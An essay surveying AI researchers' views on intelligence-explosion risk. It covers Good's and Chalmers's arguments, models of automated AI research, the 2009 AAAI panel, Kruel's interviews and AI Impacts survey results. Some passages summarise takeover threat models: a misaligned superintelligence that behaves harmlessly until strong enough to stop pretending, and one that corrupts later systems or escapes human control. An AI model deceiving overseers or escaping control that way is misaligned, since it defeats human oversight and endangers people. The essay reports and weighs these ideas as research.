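# Do AI researchers take the risk of an intelligence explosion seriously? What surveys, conversations and conduct show

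## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would taking the risk seriously mean?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn, so that capability grows at an accelerating pace. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in the 1960s. For decades people discussed it mostly outside universities, on internet forums and in popular books, and few AI researchers had occasion to say what they thought of it. Since 2009 they have had many opportunities, in meetings, open letters, surveys, interviews, and private conversations with people who worry about the danger. Their responses are hard to interpret because "the risk of an intelligence explosion" covers several claims, and "taking it seriously" can mean anything from not dismissing the idea to changing jobs because of it.

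The mechanism behind an intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or its successors, which then do the same. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the term in a purely structural sense, to mean that AI development feeds on its own output. This need not involve a single machine rewriting its own code. A company whose current models write code for its next models already has a weak form of the loop. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term even where people still do almost all of the work, and even where the gains quickly fizzle out, so recursive self-improvement in his sense can happen without an explosion.

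### Good's argument

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, names Alan Turing as a forerunner. In 1951 Turing expected thinking machines to soon surpass people and eventually take control. Good first explained in full how this could happen in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a human baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton for a little more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that point Good expected an "explosive" development in science, meaning far faster progress than any science had ever seen.

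He considered two ways the chain might break. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. Or a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, in which case its owners could let it improve itself instead.

A few years later Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed the argument into a few lines, which come to this:

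1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Ord points out that Good left the repetition in the last step implicit, and the argument depends mostly on that repetition. The first ultraintelligent machine is by definition better than people at designing machines, but it doesn't follow that the tenth will find much to improve in the ninth.

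In *The Singularity* (another common name for the explosion), the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made this gap precise by rebuilding the argument premise by premise. He called its most crucial assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations multiply the starting level by more than 100. In Chalmers's illustration of how the thesis might fail, a 10 percent gain leads to only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The machines then keep building better machines forever, but the total improvement never passes about 21 percent.

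Recent versions of the argument are about the research departments of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it further. The paper concentrates on software because a better model can be put to work on research almost at once, while better chips typically require years of manufacturing and construction.

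Whether the loop accelerates depends, in their account, on the returns to research effort, or r. This measures whether a growing AI workforce outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, once AI does all of the research. Progress slows if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, and they call the uncertainty substantial. The estimates also leave out other bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

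Ord studies a similar threshold through a growth equation. If A stands for capability, a common model is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

If p equals 1, growth is exponential, and if p is above 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally to happen; the model would stop fitting some time before. He also shows that the time for each trip round the loop must shrink towards zero to produce such a curve, a condition the equation doesn't make explicit. A loop that always includes a three-month training run can't meet that condition, however large each improvement is, though it could still produce growth fast enough to alarm people.

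### Four claims in one phrase

A person who worries about an intelligence explosion usually holds all of the following, and a person who agrees with one of them may hold none of the others:

- AI will speed up AI research.
- The speed-up will be explosive.
- The result could escape human control or cause a catastrophe.
- Work on the problem is worth doing now.

By 2026 the speed-up is partly documented. Chan and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, a frontier lab, that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. A share of code isn't a rate of progress, and better tools sometimes fail to make people more productive. Still, a researcher who agrees in 2026 that AI helps to build AI is mostly describing current practice, whereas in 2009 they would have been making a prediction.

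An explosive speed-up is a much stronger claim, and people define it in different ways. Chan and colleagues require AI to compress years of advances into months or less. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) gave their interviewees in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* a definition that included exponential growth in capabilities and a process that, past a certain point, sustains itself without human intervention. A researcher who expects five years of progress in six months, with people still directing the work, could expect an explosion under the first definition but not the second. Survey designers have used other wordings.

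AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly polled AI researchers, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI differs from an intelligence explosion because it refers to a level of capability rather than the pace of improvement. Machines could reach HLMI gradually, over many decades. The self-improvement loop could also, in principle, begin well below HLMI, since, as Chalmers notes, it requires only a system able to design a better one, which then does the same.

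Good himself believed in the explosion without dwelling on the danger. In his 1962 essay he imagined machines that eliminate disease and offer political advice, and he wanted a single such oracle under United Nations control. His later essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In its most famous sentence, he calls that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers ends his quotation just before those words. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept them when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), and complained that Good had not followed up the most disturbing implications.

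Much of the case for danger rests on the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers want and not just what they specified. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that promoted concern about the explosion. They expected a superintelligent system with the wrong goal to cause harm through indifference rather than malice, by using energy and materials that people need to live. They thought it might act harmlessly until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Ord adds that one misaligned system inside the loop could deliberately corrupt every system after it. An explosion makes these dangers worse by leaving less time to notice and repair faults. But slow progress could also lead to systems that nobody controls, so a researcher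 can dismiss the idea of an explosion and still fear AI.

Yudkowsky and colleagues addressed timing under the heading "Is Concern Premature?" They granted that nobody knew how to build an AI with human-level intelligence, but argued that the high stakes and the uncertainty about when it would arrive justified some preparation. They also granted that risk reduction would become easier to study as advanced AI came closer. Someone who accepts the danger but prefers to wait would make the same point. They responded by favouring early work whose benefits compound.

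A researcher can believe that AI speeds up AI research without expecting an intelligence explosion. A hypothetical engineer at a frontier lab used to spend half her week writing code and the other half waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. She firmly believes that AI speeds up AI research, because AI agents now write nearly all of the code and she expects to do almost twice as much research as before. She also knows that even if coding took no time, the other half of her work would remain, so her output could at most double. Experiments need scarce computing power, training runs last for months, and researchers find the easy ideas first. She therefore doesn't expect an explosion.

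She also doesn't expect a catastrophe, because she thinks each model will be only somewhat better than the last and her colleagues will have time to find its faults. This is a separate judgement from her forecast of the pace, since a colleague could share that forecast and still fear a gradual loss of control. She believes that safety research on runaway systems would today target the wrong designs, and she would rather fix models that misreport their own results. Yet if asked whether AI will accelerate AI research, she says "obviously". An interviewer who counted that answer as concern about an intelligence explosion would be wrong about how fast she expects progress to be, how dangerous she thinks it is, and what she thinks researchers should work on.

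### From "it's possible" to a change of work

People also differ in how far they commit themselves. Saying that a catastrophic explosion is possible rules out almost nothing, since an asteroid strike is possible too. Giving a probability commits them to a number that others can compare and criticise. Calling the risk important also involves a judgement about the stakes. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 2 percent may find that intolerable, while someone who thinks an explosion is likely may expect it to go well. Ranking the risk above other problems goes further, because many problems can be important at once. The last step is to change what they work on or fund.

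In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". That is a probability for a premise of the argument, not for a disaster. He wrote that even a small chance of a singularity made it worth thinking about how to influence the outcome. He took the subject seriously enough to write a long paper on it, but none of this commits him to ranking the problem above nuclear war or poverty.

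The usual kinds of evidence about researchers reach different distances along this path.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | Possibility, probability and importance; ranking, if the questions force a comparison | An answer costs nothing, and nobody asks a follow-up question |
| Interview | The same, plus the reasons and which of the claims the person accepts | Small numbers; the researcher knows what the interviewer studies |
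| Meeting | What researchers will say in front of colleagues, sometimes a joint view of importance | The organisers choose the guests, and doubters may keep quiet |
| Private conversation | A candid probability, or objections the person would not publish | Agreement can be mere politeness |
| Advice to a funder | Ranking, because a grant for one problem is money lost to another | The adviser is spending someone else's money |
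| Conduct | A change of work or spending | People take jobs for many reasons |

Stronger evidence is scarcer. A questionnaire can go out to a whole field in a week, but researchers change careers one at a time, and most leave no record of their reasons. Staying in the same field is also ambiguous, because a specialist in computer vision may accept every one of the claims and conclude, perhaps correctly, that she has nothing to contribute.

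### What researchers believe, and whether they are right

All of this evidence is mainly about what researchers believe, and they may be wrong. In 1962 Good guessed that his chain of events would happen in 1978, and Chalmers records that he later predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. There is no reason to doubt that Good meant what he wrote, but both dates passed without such a machine. r could just as easily be well above 1 while every researcher in the field thinks an intelligence explosion is absurd.

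Opinion surveys can't replace measurements as evidence of whether an explosion is coming. Chan and colleagues ask for data on how labs divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and on how far computing power, training time and hard-to-automate tasks slow progress.

People's opinions are evidence when they have seen something relevant, and how much they have seen varies from claim to claim. Much of the data on automated research is held inside AI companies, so an engineer there knows things about how much AI speeds up research that outsiders can only guess at. Her work doesn't give her comparable insight into whether governments could contain a misaligned system, or how much a year of safety research would achieve. Her opinion on the speed-up therefore deserves much more weight than her opinion on catastrophe, whether she is optimistic or pessimistic.

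## What did AI researchers say when the question was first put to them?

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, set up a panel on the long-term effects of AI research. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, published by AAAI, lists 25 participants, including Sebastian Thrun, known for his work on self-driving cars, and the machine learning researchers Andrew Ng and David McAllester. After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 of the 25 met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California.

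One group within the panel considered the pace of progress and the fear of losing control, and read earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report, summed up the outcome as "overall skepticism" about an explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. It described an explosion as computers one day designing computers more intelligent than themselves. That description covers only the first step of Good's loop, not the acceleration, so it isn't clear whether the panel doubted that step or the runaway that might follow.

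The group wanted to tell people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, and to explain why scientists felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman didn't give that explanation. The closest they came was a comparison with the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where molecular biologists discussed recombinant DNA. The biologists had a new, fast-moving technique and had recently halted some of their own experiments. AI, by contrast, had progressed gracefully, and its own scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. That slow pace is a reason to think an explosion isn't close, but it has little bearing on whether one could happen eventually.

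Yet in the same report, some panelists called for more research to define "intelligence explosion" and distinguish kinds of accelerating intelligence, which they thought would help people understand how likely and risky each kind was. Someone who feared an explosion would want this research, but a sceptic might also ask for a definition, either as a courtesy to people who worry or to complain politely that the idea is too vague to assess.

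The rest of the report helps to decide between these readings. Horvitz and Selman credited the call to "some panelists", but described a "shared sense" that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. They knew of no attacks by malicious software that uses AI, but they reported a shared view that it was wise to invest in research on defences before any evidence appeared. So the panel was willing to recommend spending on a danger that nobody had yet seen, but it made no comparable recommendation about an explosion. Instead, it proposed telling outsiders that an explosion was unlikely, without waiting for research into how likely it was.

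At least one member, McAllester, probably did want that research because he was worried. The blogger Scott Alexander later collected his statements in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. According to Alexander, McAllester chaired the panel's group on long-term control. In one account of a conversation with him, McAllester predicted an "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer repeatedly bootstraps itself into a better one. He wouldn't name a date, but he thought it could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. A newspaper reported that he called the prospect "incredibly dangerous".

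The call for a better definition is therefore very weak evidence that the panel as a whole was concerned, although a few members may have meant it seriously. Horvitz and Selman reported no vote and no probabilities, so one member or ten could have dissented from the "overall" scepticism they described. People who only followed the news may have got a different impression. In July 2009, a month before the interim report, the *New York Times* covered the study under a headline about scientists worrying that machines may outsmart man.

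### Kruel's interviews

Alexander Kruel questioned researchers individually and published their answers with their names. He was an amateur, and told them he was neither a journalist nor an academic. He posted most of the replies as XiXiDu on LessWrong, a community blog where many readers already took the danger seriously. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the interviews to 2011–2013.

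Kruel first wrote to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who never replied. His other targets included university researchers, the US defence research agency DARPA, various companies, and teams like the one behind IBM's quiz-playing system Watson. The list of interviews on LessWrong names 36 people who answered. Most worked on AI, but the list includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the historian Richard Carrier, and the neuroscientists Randal Koene and Mark Changizi. It doesn't give the number of people who received the email, so readers can't calculate a response rate from it.

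In the early interviews Kruel asked about the following:

1. The years by which the researcher gave a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence, if no global catastrophe halted progress.
2. The probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI", which he defined as self-modifying general AI that is "not provably non-dangerous".
3. The probability that a human-level system would modify itself up to "massive superhuman intelligence" within hours, within days, or in under five years.
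4. Whether it was important to make AI provably friendly before trying to build general AI, and how much more money the problem needed.
5. Whether the risks from AI outweighed other threats to human existence, such as advanced nanotechnology.
6. How awareness of the risks compared with the ideal level.
7. Whether any milestone would convince the researcher that human-level AI was less than five years away.

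He later added an eighth question, about whether they knew certain formal theories of optimal AI. The third question comes closest to the idea of an intelligence explosion, and answers to it ranged from zero to 90 percent.

| Researcher | Rapid self-improvement to superhuman intelligence | Human extinction from badly done AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | "High for the next few decades" (within hours or days) | "Low for the next few months" |
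| Nils Nilsson | 5% within hours, 50% within days, 90% within five years | 0.01% this century |
| Hector Levesque | "Good" | "Low" |
| Michael Littman | Essentially zero within hours or days, 1% within five years | Essentially zero |
| Pat Hayes | Zero | Zero |

Hayes, an AI researcher, called the idea of extinction by AI "ludicrous". He ruled out rapid self-improvement because nobody had ever demonstrated useful self-modification. That was a limit of the technology of the day, and it hardly justifies a probability of zero for all later systems.

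Littman had a better argument. He worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring. In Kruel's *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, he doubted that even superhuman introspection could "turbocharge" intelligence. He argued that a system also has to test its ideas in the real world, because simulations are only good enough for proposing solutions. He raised his answer to 1 percent when the period was five years, because that would allow at least some experimentation.

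The answers from Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, are harder to classify. In Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, he replaced "human-level intelligence" with a test of whether machines could do about 80 percent of human jobs at least as well as people, and he gave them a 50 percent chance of passing it by 2050. Combined with his answer of 90 percent to the third question, that implies about a 45 percent chance of a rapid climb to superhuman intelligence by 2055. Yet he put the chance of extinction during the century at one in ten thousand.

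Some LessWrong commenters found this odd. One suggested that Nilsson was thinking of machines that automate production, which would have no particular reason to take over. His numbers are consistent, but he didn't explain why he was so confident that an explosion wouldn't lead to a catastrophe.

Nilsson also called LessWrong's goals "extremely important". He wanted slightly more money spent on making AI friendly, and vastly more as general AI came closer. But in the same reply he rated nuclear terrorism and environmental problems as greater threats than AI this century.

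David Plaisted, a computer scientist, had long wondered about these questions and was surprised that people weren't more concerned. He wasn't worried himself, because the problems of AI still seemed very difficult and he expected people to take safeguards. William Uther, whose answers appear in Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, expected AI problems to be less like *The Terminator* and more like the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water after the house has flooded. This is close to the alignment problem, but Uther found it less worrying because such an AI wouldn't be trying to hurt anyone. A commenter pointed out that Uther had apparently assumed the people asking were afraid of malicious robots, when they were actually afraid of AI that, like the broom, does harm without intending it.

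### Researchers who forecast their own success

Schmidhuber's answer was the most favourable to an explosion, because "some of our own work seems to be almost there", by which he meant the Gödel machine, a theoretical program he had published in 2003. It can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change would serve its goals. Schmidhuber conceded that a large fixed overhead still mattered for many practical problems, but he thought usable general problem solvers might come soon. He also thought any attempt to ensure that only friendly AIs exist was doomed, because once someone published a practical recipe, users would give their machines many different goals.

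Schmidhuber's "high" is therefore partly a forecast about his own research programme. Commenters on his interview discussed whether this was a common problem. One recalled a survey at a conference on artificial general intelligence in which most predicted dates fell within the next few decades, roughly the rest of the respondents' careers, with far fewer after that. He had talked with such researchers and had the impression that some thought their own approach had a good chance and that nobody else could succeed if they couldn't. Someone who reasons this way will overestimate the chance of succeeding early and underestimate the chance that somebody else will succeed later.

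Another commenter disagreed. In his experience, people who studied the technical literature more closely came to expect general AI sooner, even if they hoped it was far off. He also didn't think the bias had much effect on Schmidhuber. Kruel's interviews can't distinguish between the two explanations, because people who believe general AI is near are more likely to work on it, but they may also talk themselves into that belief because they work on it.

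Researchers also had reasons to err in the other direction, by understating the risk. Littman told Kruel that his group used robots to demonstrate its learning algorithms, and that after every demonstration someone asked whether this was the first step toward Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. He said the question stopped all useful discussion of the research. A researcher who has heard it many times may say no out of habit. Littman, who had run a similar survey at Princeton in 2001, thought such surveys revealed more about researchers' mental state than about the future.

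The numbers are best read as rough estimates. Nilsson called his own answers "maybe hasty", and Brandon Rohrer, who put the chance of rapid self-improvement below 1 percent, described his as wild guesses with no scientific basis. The answers also weren't fully independent, because Kruel published them as he went along. Rohrer said he had enjoyed reading the earlier replies, and Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London who called the third question "rather silly", wrote that he agreed with Hayes.

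Some LessWrong readers blamed the questions. One warned that they were loaded and might make researchers less receptive to serious arguments later. Others complained about the phrase "human-level intelligence", which several interviewees had criticized at length in their replies. In his later questionnaire, Kruel asked about AI that was roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. On LessWrong's *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI*, he defended his questions as neutral and pointed out that he had twice asked the community to improve them. They were neutral in the sense that they allowed an answer of zero, but researchers who had never met the argument had to guess what Kruel was worried about, and some seem to have assumed he meant the kind of AI shown in films.

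The audience may also have discouraged people from answering. Kruel relayed one researcher's joke that, given the comments, they might not post anything. Another remark read, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." If sceptics expected this treatment, they had less reason to reply, though Hayes and Bentley clearly weren't put off.

Kruel's interviews show that by 2013 established researchers held almost every possible view, from Hayes's zero to Nilsson's 90 percent. Without a response rate or a random sample, the interviews don't show how common each view was. The most direct evidence on that is Schmidhuber's remark that some AI researchers were interested in the risks but most didn't think them relevant yet. Schmidhuber was hardly a sceptic, and his impression agrees with the AAAI panel's.

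### Puerto Rico

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before to reduce large-scale risks from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. The conference led to an open letter and a grant programme. Selman gave a talk there on how opinion had changed since the AAAI panel, which he had co-chaired.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for that talk, Selman recalled that the panel had generally wanted careful study, without much urgency, and had found warnings from outside AI too alarmist. Five years later, he added, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently because progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically. His slides may understate this change, since they describe the panel's view more gently than the "overall skepticism" he and Horvitz had reported in 2009.

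His main reason was that machine perception had begun to work. For fifty years researchers had built techniques for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that something else would tell the machine what was in front of it. Even the robot car Stanley had driven "blind" in 2005, as Selman put it. Once systems could see and hear, those older techniques became useful in the real world. He also pointed to deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed far more data and computing power than anyone had then. Many researchers had given up on neural networks and hadn't predicted their success. His last reason was that companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing in the field on an unprecedented scale.

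These reasons make the change of mood more credible, because the researchers Selman described had seen something new in their own field and one of their predictions had failed. But his reasons all concern general progress in AI, not AI that improves AI or the difficulty of controlling a more capable system. A researcher could accept all of them and expect human-level AI decades earlier than before, yet still reject an intelligence explosion. Selman also listed common sense and the deeper meaning of language as important unknowns.

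"A good fraction" is also one person's impression, not based on a count. Selman was better placed than most to notice a change, and he had no obvious motive to exaggerate, since he had signed a sceptical report in 2009. But he was speaking at a conference whose organisers were worried about AI, and worried researchers were more likely to attend.

Selman reported no consensus on what to do. The biologists in 1975 had faced immediate dangers, which they could reduce with physical containment and a ban on certain experiments. Selman thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technologies would be much harder. He preferred safeguards within the systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate programs to monitor them. He recommended these to his colleagues as interesting research opportunities, which made them easy for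 researchers to agree to.

Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, accepted much more of the argument in his talk at the conference. Alexander quotes him on Slate Star Codex as seeing a significant chance of human-level AI within the lifetimes of those present. Sutton said humans would not control such systems, and that people who made superintelligent slaves would end up with superintelligent adversaries. He wanted social and legal arrangements to make sure things went well, but he also thought it inevitable that ordinary humans would become less important.

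Other researchers hadn't changed their minds. In the same month, Littman published an article dismissing the enslavement or destruction of humanity by superintelligent machines as "purely science fiction" (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*). He now argued partly from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires. Some problems connected with human intelligence appear to get so much harder as they get larger that faster computers help very little.

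### Private concern

Alexander quotes a stronger claim about the change of mood from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Russell said that senior people who had never shown concern in public privately thought the field needed to take the issue very seriously.

Russell had good access to such people, and some of the public record supports him. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote on his website that he had taken the idea of a singularity very seriously since 2006. He introduced this as going out on a limb in "proper scientific circles". McAllester also complained that most academic computer scientists dismissed any talk of real success in AI. If Davison felt the need to apologise for the subject on his own website, others probably kept quiet about it, and public statements would understate the amount of concern.

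But Russell named nobody, gave no number and didn't say what his colleagues had told him. "We need to take this seriously" could mean a fear of extinction or a wish for better software testing. His colleagues also knew his opinions, since he was publicly campaigning on the issue and sat on the advisory boards of two organisations concerned with it. People with doubts may have shared them with Ng instead. Russell's report is good evidence that some senior researchers were more worried than they appeared, but not that many were, and nobody outside those conversations can check how worried they were.

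### Two lists

By 2015 journalists were responding to public warnings from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates by claiming that real AI researchers weren't worried. In May the writer Ramez Naam asked what "actual AI researchers" thought and quoted several who were unconcerned. *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015) identifies them as Littman and three of his peers. Alexander considered this cherry-picking and published his own list.

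Alexander said he included only the most prestigious researchers in AI or machine learning, which meant full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, or very well-respected scientists at large companies. They also had to have made several strong statements in support of "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". Ten living researchers qualified, among them Russell, McAllester, Sutton, Schmidhuber, Davison and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Alexander added Turing and Good.

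Because that last criterion says "and/or", a researcher could qualify by predicting an explosion and looking forward to it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist on the list, expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. For Moravec and the roboticist Murray Shanahan, Alexander relied on publishers' descriptions of their books. Schmidhuber's strongest words about danger were that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable". So the list contains ten people who took the idea of superhuman AI seriously, but fewer who were clearly afraid of it.

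Alexander's list refutes the claim he was answering, that no genuine AI researcher is worried, since Russell alone is a counterexample. The list can't show what share of researchers agreed with Russell, because Alexander searched for people who held a particular view and didn't count everyone who met his standard of prestige. Ten people could be a tenth of the leading researchers or a hundredth, depending on how many there were. Naam's four have the same problem. The AAAI panel could have supplied names for both sides, since McAllester was on Alexander's list and Ng was one of the sceptics journalists regularly quoted. Alexander's criteria also excluded anyone who had kept their concern private, so if Russell was right about his colleagues, the list was too short.

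As Alexander read them, sceptics and believers both thought that a few bright people should start on the early parts of the problem but that nobody should panic or ban research, so he didn't think the field was divided into two camps. Krakovna (2015) repeated this in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, on the Future of Life Institute's website, and concluded that researchers agreed that hype is bad and research into the risks is good.

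Littman doesn't fit this description, although he was on Naam's list. He had told Kruel that proving an AI friendly was impossible and that people were already "hypersensitive" about the risks. According to *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), he still didn't consider work on long-term AI risk valuable two years after the lists appeared. He expected machines as intelligent as people eventually, but thought they were very far off. Bentley had told Kruel that there was no real risk and wouldn't be for a very long time. Both men could have agreed with Alexander's believers that panic and bans were foolish, but disagreed with them about whether anyone should work on the problem.

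## What do AI researchers answer in large surveys?

Neither Kruel's interviews nor Alexander's list could show how common a view was among AI researchers. A large survey gives a better estimate, because its organisers put the same questions to hundreds or thousands of people and know how many they invited. Several surveys have included questions about an intelligence explosion or something very like it, though none of the questions exactly matches Good's argument.

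### The questions

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI and on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 answered. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) modestly, as a machine that could at least match an ordinary person in most jobs, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017).

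Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that such a machine existed and to estimate the chance that machine intelligence "that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow within two years and within 30 years. The median answers were 10 percent and 75 percent. Among the most-cited authors, the medians were lower, at 5 and 50 percent. The question did not specify how machines would reach that level, so a respondent who gave a high figure for 30 years may have expected human researchers to keep improving them. The two-year answer is closer to a judgement about an explosion, because human researchers working alone would have little time to make those improvements.

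AI Impacts kept a stricter version of this question and added two others. In May and June 2016 it invited everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 people (21 percent) responded. It repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 respondents, and in October 2023 with 2,778 who had published in six conferences and journals. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of the questions stayed identical. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions, so only a few hundred people in each survey answered the three about an explosion:

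1. **The argument.** Respondents read that if AI systems "do nearly all research and development", better AI will speed up technology in general and AI itself. They also read that in less than five years this loop "could" make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster", which means more than ten times as fast. AI Impacts then asked how likely they found this argument to be "broadly correct".
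2. **Technological progress.** How likely is it that global technological progress will dramatically increase within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years?
3. **Machine capability.** How likely is it that AI will be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years?

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compared the median answers from all three surveys.

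| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

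The first row contains a range because respondents chose from five options. In 2016 they divided as follows:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

The median for that year is fragile because it falls on the border between "about even" and "unlikely": the top three options add up to 50 percent, and so do the bottom two. Only 29 percent thought the argument more likely right than wrong, and the most common answer was "quite unlikely". Still, about three-quarters gave it a chance of more than 20 percent, so Hayes's zero was far from typical of the people who answered.

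Respondents also disagreed on the other two questions. In 2016, a quarter of them put the chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI at 5 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 50 percent or more. The middle half of the estimates for vastly superior AI within the same two years ranged from 1 to 25 percent.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives detailed figures on timing, extinction and the preferred pace of progress. Neither reports answers to the explosion questions. The medians in the table therefore come from October 2023 at the latest, when AI still wrote very little of the code at frontier labs.

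### Can one person hold all three views?

Researchers may seem inconsistent when they call the argument about as likely right as wrong but give an explosion only a 20 percent, or 10 percent, chance. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, described the 2023 results as "full of contradictions". But these figures are medians, and they may come from partly different people because each person saw a random selection of questions.

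Her 10 percent for vastly superior AI is consistent with her 20 percent for explosive technological progress, because machines only slightly better than human engineers could speed up technology enormously if companies ran millions of copies of them. Over 30 years she gives 80 percent to explosive progress and 60 percent to vastly superior AI, so she must give at least 20 percent to explosive progress without vastly superior AI. In Good's argument, by contrast, the machines' intelligence grows far beyond ours.

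Her answer about the argument is harder to fit in. She gives explosive progress 20 percent within two years of HLMI and 80 percent within 30, which leaves 60 percentage points for the 28 years in between. If she spreads them evenly, she adds about two points a year and reaches only 26 percent five years after HLMI. Yet she has just given between 41 and 60 percent to an argument in which technology becomes ten times faster in under five years. (This assumes that "dramatically" means about tenfold.) She can escape the conflict in at least three ways:

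- She may expect most of the acceleration between the second and fifth years, perhaps because laboratories and factories take time to build.
- She may start the clock later. AI Impacts defines HLMI by what is feasible, but the argument begins when AI systems actually do nearly all research. If companies take ten years to hand their research over, the five years of the argument begin ten years after HLMI.
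- She may have noticed the word "could". Someone can accept that a feedback loop could make progress ten times faster while expecting that it probably won't.

A person who reads the question in the third way has agreed to very little. Grace and colleagues drop this distinction in a caption, where they describe respondents as judging how likely it is that progress "becomes" more than ten times faster within five years of HLMI. They are more careful in their overall summary, where they conclude that the median participant didn't expect such a rapid acceleration but gave it substantial credence.

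Someone could also expect an explosion and still give low answers to the second question. They might think the self-improvement loop will begin before HLMI, when machines are good at AI research but still bad at other work, such as plumbing. Most of the acceleration could then be over by the time machines can do everything, so they might see little reason to expect another dramatic increase after that.

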